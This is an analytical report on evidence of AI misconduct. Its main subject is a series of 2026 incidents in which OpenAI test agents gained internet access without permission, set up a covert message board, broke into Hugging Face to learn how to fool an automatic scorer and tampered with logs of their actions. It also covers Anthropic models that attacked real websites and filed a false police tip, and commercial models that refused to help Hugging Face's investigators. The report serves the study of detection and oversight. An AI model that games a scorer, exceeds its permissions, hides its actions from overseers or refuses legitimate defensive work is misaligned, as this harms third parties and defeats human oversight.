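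High rates of misconduct show that training has failed to prevent it, and pessimists can cite them against anyone who thinks good behaviour comes automatically. But a high rate alone doesn't show that a model has a settled hidden goal, as the results for GPT-4.1 illustrate. Optimists may answer that researchers found the blackmail problem in a laboratory and that Anthropic greatly reduced it within about a year, which is how Yann LeCun expects progress to go. That answer would be weaker if the same kind of misconduct kept returning in new forms, and the sabotage and mislabelling found in 2026 are an early sign that it might.

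For a pragmatist, a rate is useful if it affects a decision. A high rate should delay a release or reduce a model's permissions, and a low rate may justify the next step while monitoring continues. METR's review is a problem for those who want limits to rise with safeguards, because it suggests that developers can't yet show that their safeguards are what keeps the risk low.

Anthropic attributes the blackmail to stories about rebellious machines, which gives some support to doubters who think that models merely imitate human text. They may attribute a high blackmail rate to a scenario that resembled such a story, and a low rate to better stories supplied by the developer. Imitation explains the dishonest judges less well, because few novels feature a machine that falsifies a label in a training database, and the judges' answers changed with the consequences even though the text they were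 judging stayed the same.

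## Evidence from real incidents

Researchers watch behaviour tests and can stop them at any moment, so real incidents are better evidence of how soon people notice unplanned misconduct, and whether they can stop it and repair the damage. The best documented incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

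### Warning signs from May to early July

OpenAI's technical report traces the trouble to 8 May, when an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal store of software packages that agents could install. Four days later, another agent left a note in the store asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart.

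By 26 May, agents were getting online through the store. Around that time, an internal team saw both the messages and the forbidden internet access. A month later, agents gained administrator rights over the store. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test responsible, and they worked out that agents were using the store to communicate and to move around the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. It continued until heavy use by the agents crashed the store on 4 July.

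The security team then discovered the takeover. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Colleagues had seen the agents communicating almost six weeks earlier, but the leaders responsible for the response had not grasped that this was happening or why it mattered. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

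On 8 July, about a day after the repair, agents found another way to get online and rebuilt the message board. The research model behind most of this activity had been in training while the earlier board and internet access existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, and rebuilding a server does not remove what a model learned in training.

### The break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without several of the safeguards in its customer versions, including filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. The agents that did most of the damage ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work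 well with other agents. Others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they report that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

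On 10 July, an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. Agents combined these with previously unknown flaws in the company's software. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, gained administrator-level control of part of its internal network and downloaded four private collections of code.

The harm to Hugging Face's customers was small. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, in which investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions but found that the agents had opened only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test. The company found no tampering with public models or data. OpenAI (2026) later added that the agents had used four accounts on other online services.

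### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Both companies had first thought that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. But within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task without solving it. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

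Impossible tasks were again a large part of the cause. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that reasoned for longer were also more likely to join in.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they were probably exceeding their permission. One paused after noting that its instructions concerned a practice target, not Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack soon joined it.

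The agents were mostly overdoing an assigned task, since OpenAI had told them to pass a test. But some drifted from their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Instrumental convergence predicts this kind of gathering. The agents' behavior fit its other well-known prediction, self-preservation, less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, and several ended their own runs in the process.

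At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In about 7% of the records, an agent had successfully disguised some action, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different logs, but they are hard to reconcile from what the investigators have published. The agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, yet Wijk and colleagues found the disguised actions in records they were relying on.

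### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that its detection system, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the activity. The agents got in on Saturday 11 July, and Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, dates the end of their access to Monday 13 July. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

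It is unclear how much its defences shortened the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs, including those of every central coordinator they identified, had ended by the morning of 12 July. The agents had also found little that would help them fool the scorer.

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI didn't know either, and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were taking over part of the company's research network. While investigating, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July they connected the agents to the break-in. They stopped the tests, and by 23 July they had stopped all work with that family of research models. Six days later they found one more version still running.

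Agents were therefore online without permission for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop them. Stopping them took a few days because their models ran on OpenAI's computers. The incident was not a loss of control as this report defines it, since people could end it without extreme cost. It might meet the European Union's broader definition, because OpenAI was not reliably directing its agents for those 11 days.

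Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced credentials. It also advised other defenders to keep a capable AI model on their own computers, because commercial models had refused to help it analyse the attack. Their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face had used an open-weight Chinese model instead. OpenAI restricted its research agents' network access, added independent layers of isolation, expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and centralised its incident response.

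OpenAI also ran preliminary experiments to see what would have happened with its usual safeguards. Its standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, and the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for customers but less relevant to tests of dangerous abilities, in which developers deliberately run some of their most capable models without these safeguards.

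### Anthropic's unintended actions

Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. It found some the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company reviewed more than 141,000 records and blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic says the earliest incidents dated from April.

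The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The models were doing the kind of task they had been given, but against real targets, rather than escaping. Anthropic took up to three months to notice.

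In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and everyday work inside the company. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

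One of these actions took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The tip did far less damage than the break-in at Hugging Face, but it is in some ways more worrying because incidents like it may be harder to detect. Hundreds of agents attacking a company leave many traces, whereas agents fill in web forms all the time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that blocks aggressive attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. That should help against break-outs, but it is not clear that it would catch an agent that was allowed to use a website and submitted something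 false.

### OpenAI's pauses and its stop mechanism

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the company's first pause in response to safety concerns. OpenAI said the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face. It had also judged that Astra, a model then in development, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which its policy required a pause. OpenAI said at the time that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

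SmarterX reports that OpenAI also aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. This monitoring would use about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic's own disclosure in October makes that claim look overconfident.

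OpenAI's new arrangements had an early test in September, when a research model got online. The monitoring worked, but the automatic stop did not. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI also has Control Room, the 35-second stop mechanism described at the start of this report.

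How long a misbehaving system stays active depends on three delays:

time active = time to notice + time to decide + time to carry out the stop

Control Room shortens only the third. In July, nearly all the delay came from not noticing. On 27 June, staff noticed but decided to let the test continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference.

| Incident (2026) | Time to detection | Time to stop | Harm | Own ends or an overdone task? |
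|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take over an internal software store, May–July | One team noticed around the time agents first got online | About 40 days after agents first got online | Outage of an internal service | Overdone task |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face: within about two days; OpenAI: 11 days after agents got back online | Tests: about a day after OpenAI's alert; most of the model family: four days | Private code and credentials taken; five customer datasets opened | Overdone task, with some drift towards the group's aims |
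| Claude attacks real systems during tests, from April | Up to three months | Same day | Unauthorised access to outside systems | Assigned task, real targets |
| Claude sends police a false tip, July | About two months, including the delay in reporting it | Nothing left to stop | A false tip, marked as spam | No separate aim reported |
| OpenAI research model gets online, September | Automatic alert | About two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert | No serious harm reported | Not established |

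eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* mentions that Meta has also disclosed a case in which a model reached a real organisation during an evaluation. In all the cases in the table, people stopped the systems once they had decided to. Detection was much less consistent.

### How each stance reads the Hugging Face case

Pessimists see the incident as a small version of what they had warned about. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a widely read Astral Codex Ten blog post, traces the prediction to the scenario *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* argued that early chatbots mostly imitated people, but that training agents to complete tasks would give them goals based on success, which they would pursue in ways nobody intended. The agents' conduct fits that description closely, even though *AI 2027* was wrong about the pace of progress.

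The same post lists several mitigating factors, including that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. It also uses economist Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI system that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has left its developer's servers and is trying to evade human control. The July agents only misbehaved. The post leaves questions open, including whether they would have resisted shutdown to protect their scores.

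For optimists, this was the sort of limited, repairable and instructive failure that Yann LeCun expects. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, concluded that AI safety requires openness and broad access to AI for defenders. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects that the open-weight Chinese model did not defend against the attack, because it only analysed it afterwards. That is true of that model, but Hugging Face had also used language models to detect the intrusion.

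The same post criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited damage, and compares this to judging a hurricane by the light rain at its edge. The comparison is a fair warning against predicting later incidents from the first. But by the rule given earlier on what counts as support, anyone who would have become more worried after a devastating first incident should be slightly reassured by a mild one. The incident is harder to reconcile with Marc Andreessen's expectation that AI will do only what people direct it to do. Nobody directed these agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that they probably should not.

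Many pragmatists blame weak safeguards. Helen Toner, who directs the Georgetown research centre CSET and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says in *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a blind spot in AI policy. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, by security specialists at the SANS Internet Storm Center, recommends familiar remedies, such as isolating whatever runs code and granting as few permissions as possible. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach relies on the same measures.

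The incident gives that approach mixed support. Monitoring did raise an alarm in June, and stopping the test then might have prevented the break-in, but the people on duty let it run. The Institute for Security and Technology had anticipated this weakness. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes two exercises the institute ran in the spring of 2025, in which participants acted out a loss of control at an AI laboratory. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. Of the advance warnings described here, this is the most specific about detection and recovery.

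Some skeptics called the incident a marketing stunt, but Platformer rejects that theory as ridiculous. The order of events is strong evidence against it, because Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. Wijk and colleagues also later had access to more than a thousand unedited records.

The doubters have a better argument when they say that OpenAI blamed its technology for a human failure. An article in Lawfare says that the company's apology "doubles as an advertisement" because it stresses how capable the models are instead of admitting negligence. WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that other experts made similar criticisms. Schneier asks why nobody is prosecuting OpenAI, and compares the case to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early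 internet in 1988. These critics have a strong point, because OpenAI let one test run after an alert and restarted others two days after discovering a takeover. But carelessness explains only why the agents had the opportunity. They still had to find unknown flaws and organise hundreds of participants, which is hard to reconcile with the view that AI is not very capable.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and LeCun both expected AI systems to fail before they became superintelligent, so the break-in is only weak evidence for one view over the other. It is stronger evidence against people who thought such an attack was far-fetched. Fortune (2026) reports that people had often dismissed such warnings as hypothetical or alarmist for years.

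### What incident records leave out

Researchers try to look beyond single cases by gathering reports of many incidents in public collections. One is the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, where anyone can submit a report, usually a news story. Its editors decide whether the event involved harm or near-harm from an AI system, and file all reports of the same event under one number. Another collection, the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is more automated. Its software finds news articles about AI, groups them into events, and distinguishes incidents that caused harm from hazards that could have.

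Software can cover far more news than human editors, though editors can check an odd case. Both collections depend on publicity, so neither could have included the false police tip as an AI incident until somebody realised that an AI system had sent it.

The number of incidents in such a collection is the product of four things:

reported incidents = N × p × d × r

Here N is the number of runs in which a system had a chance to misbehave, p is the share of those runs in which it did, d is the share of the misbehaviour that somebody noticed, and r is the share of noticed cases that somebody reported. If N grows tenfold and p halves while d and r stay the same, there will be five times as many reports, even though each run has become safer. The series of disclosures in the second half of 2026 also reflects a rise in d, because Anthropic found its cases by looking for them after OpenAI's admission.

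Anthropic has published a count of the records it searched, which is rare. According to The Next Web, the company scanned 481 million records and found four incidents, or about one in 120 million. But many of those records probably come from runs in which Claude had no opportunity to affect an outside system. If only the roughly 141,000 records in the July review were counted, four incidents would be about one in 35,000, more than 3,000 times the first rate. Which rate is more useful depends on how many runs gave Claude that opportunity.

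A usable rate would need a count of those runs, and companies would have to agree on what counts as an incident and how to grade its severity. It would also need an estimate of how many incidents everyone missed. Two teams could produce this estimate by searching the same records independently. If one finds 20 incidents, the other finds 10, and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 10 / 5 = 40. The teams have found 25 between them, so about 15 remain undiscovered. The method assumes that every incident is equally easy to find, so it would undercount any that an agent had hidden well.

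For now, most of the evidence comes from the companies whose systems misbehaved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, which excluded most of the earlier warnings and the later takeover of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the findings. The investigators took no payment, and they say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Hugging Face was an independent witness, but most incidents inside a laboratory have no outside victim to report them.

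Small failures may also be a poor guide to large ones. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, and investigators could read their reasoning and messages. A system trying to fool people might leave a misleading record. The models in these incidents also ran on computers that their developers could switch off, so nobody had to remove a capable system that had copied itself elsewhere.
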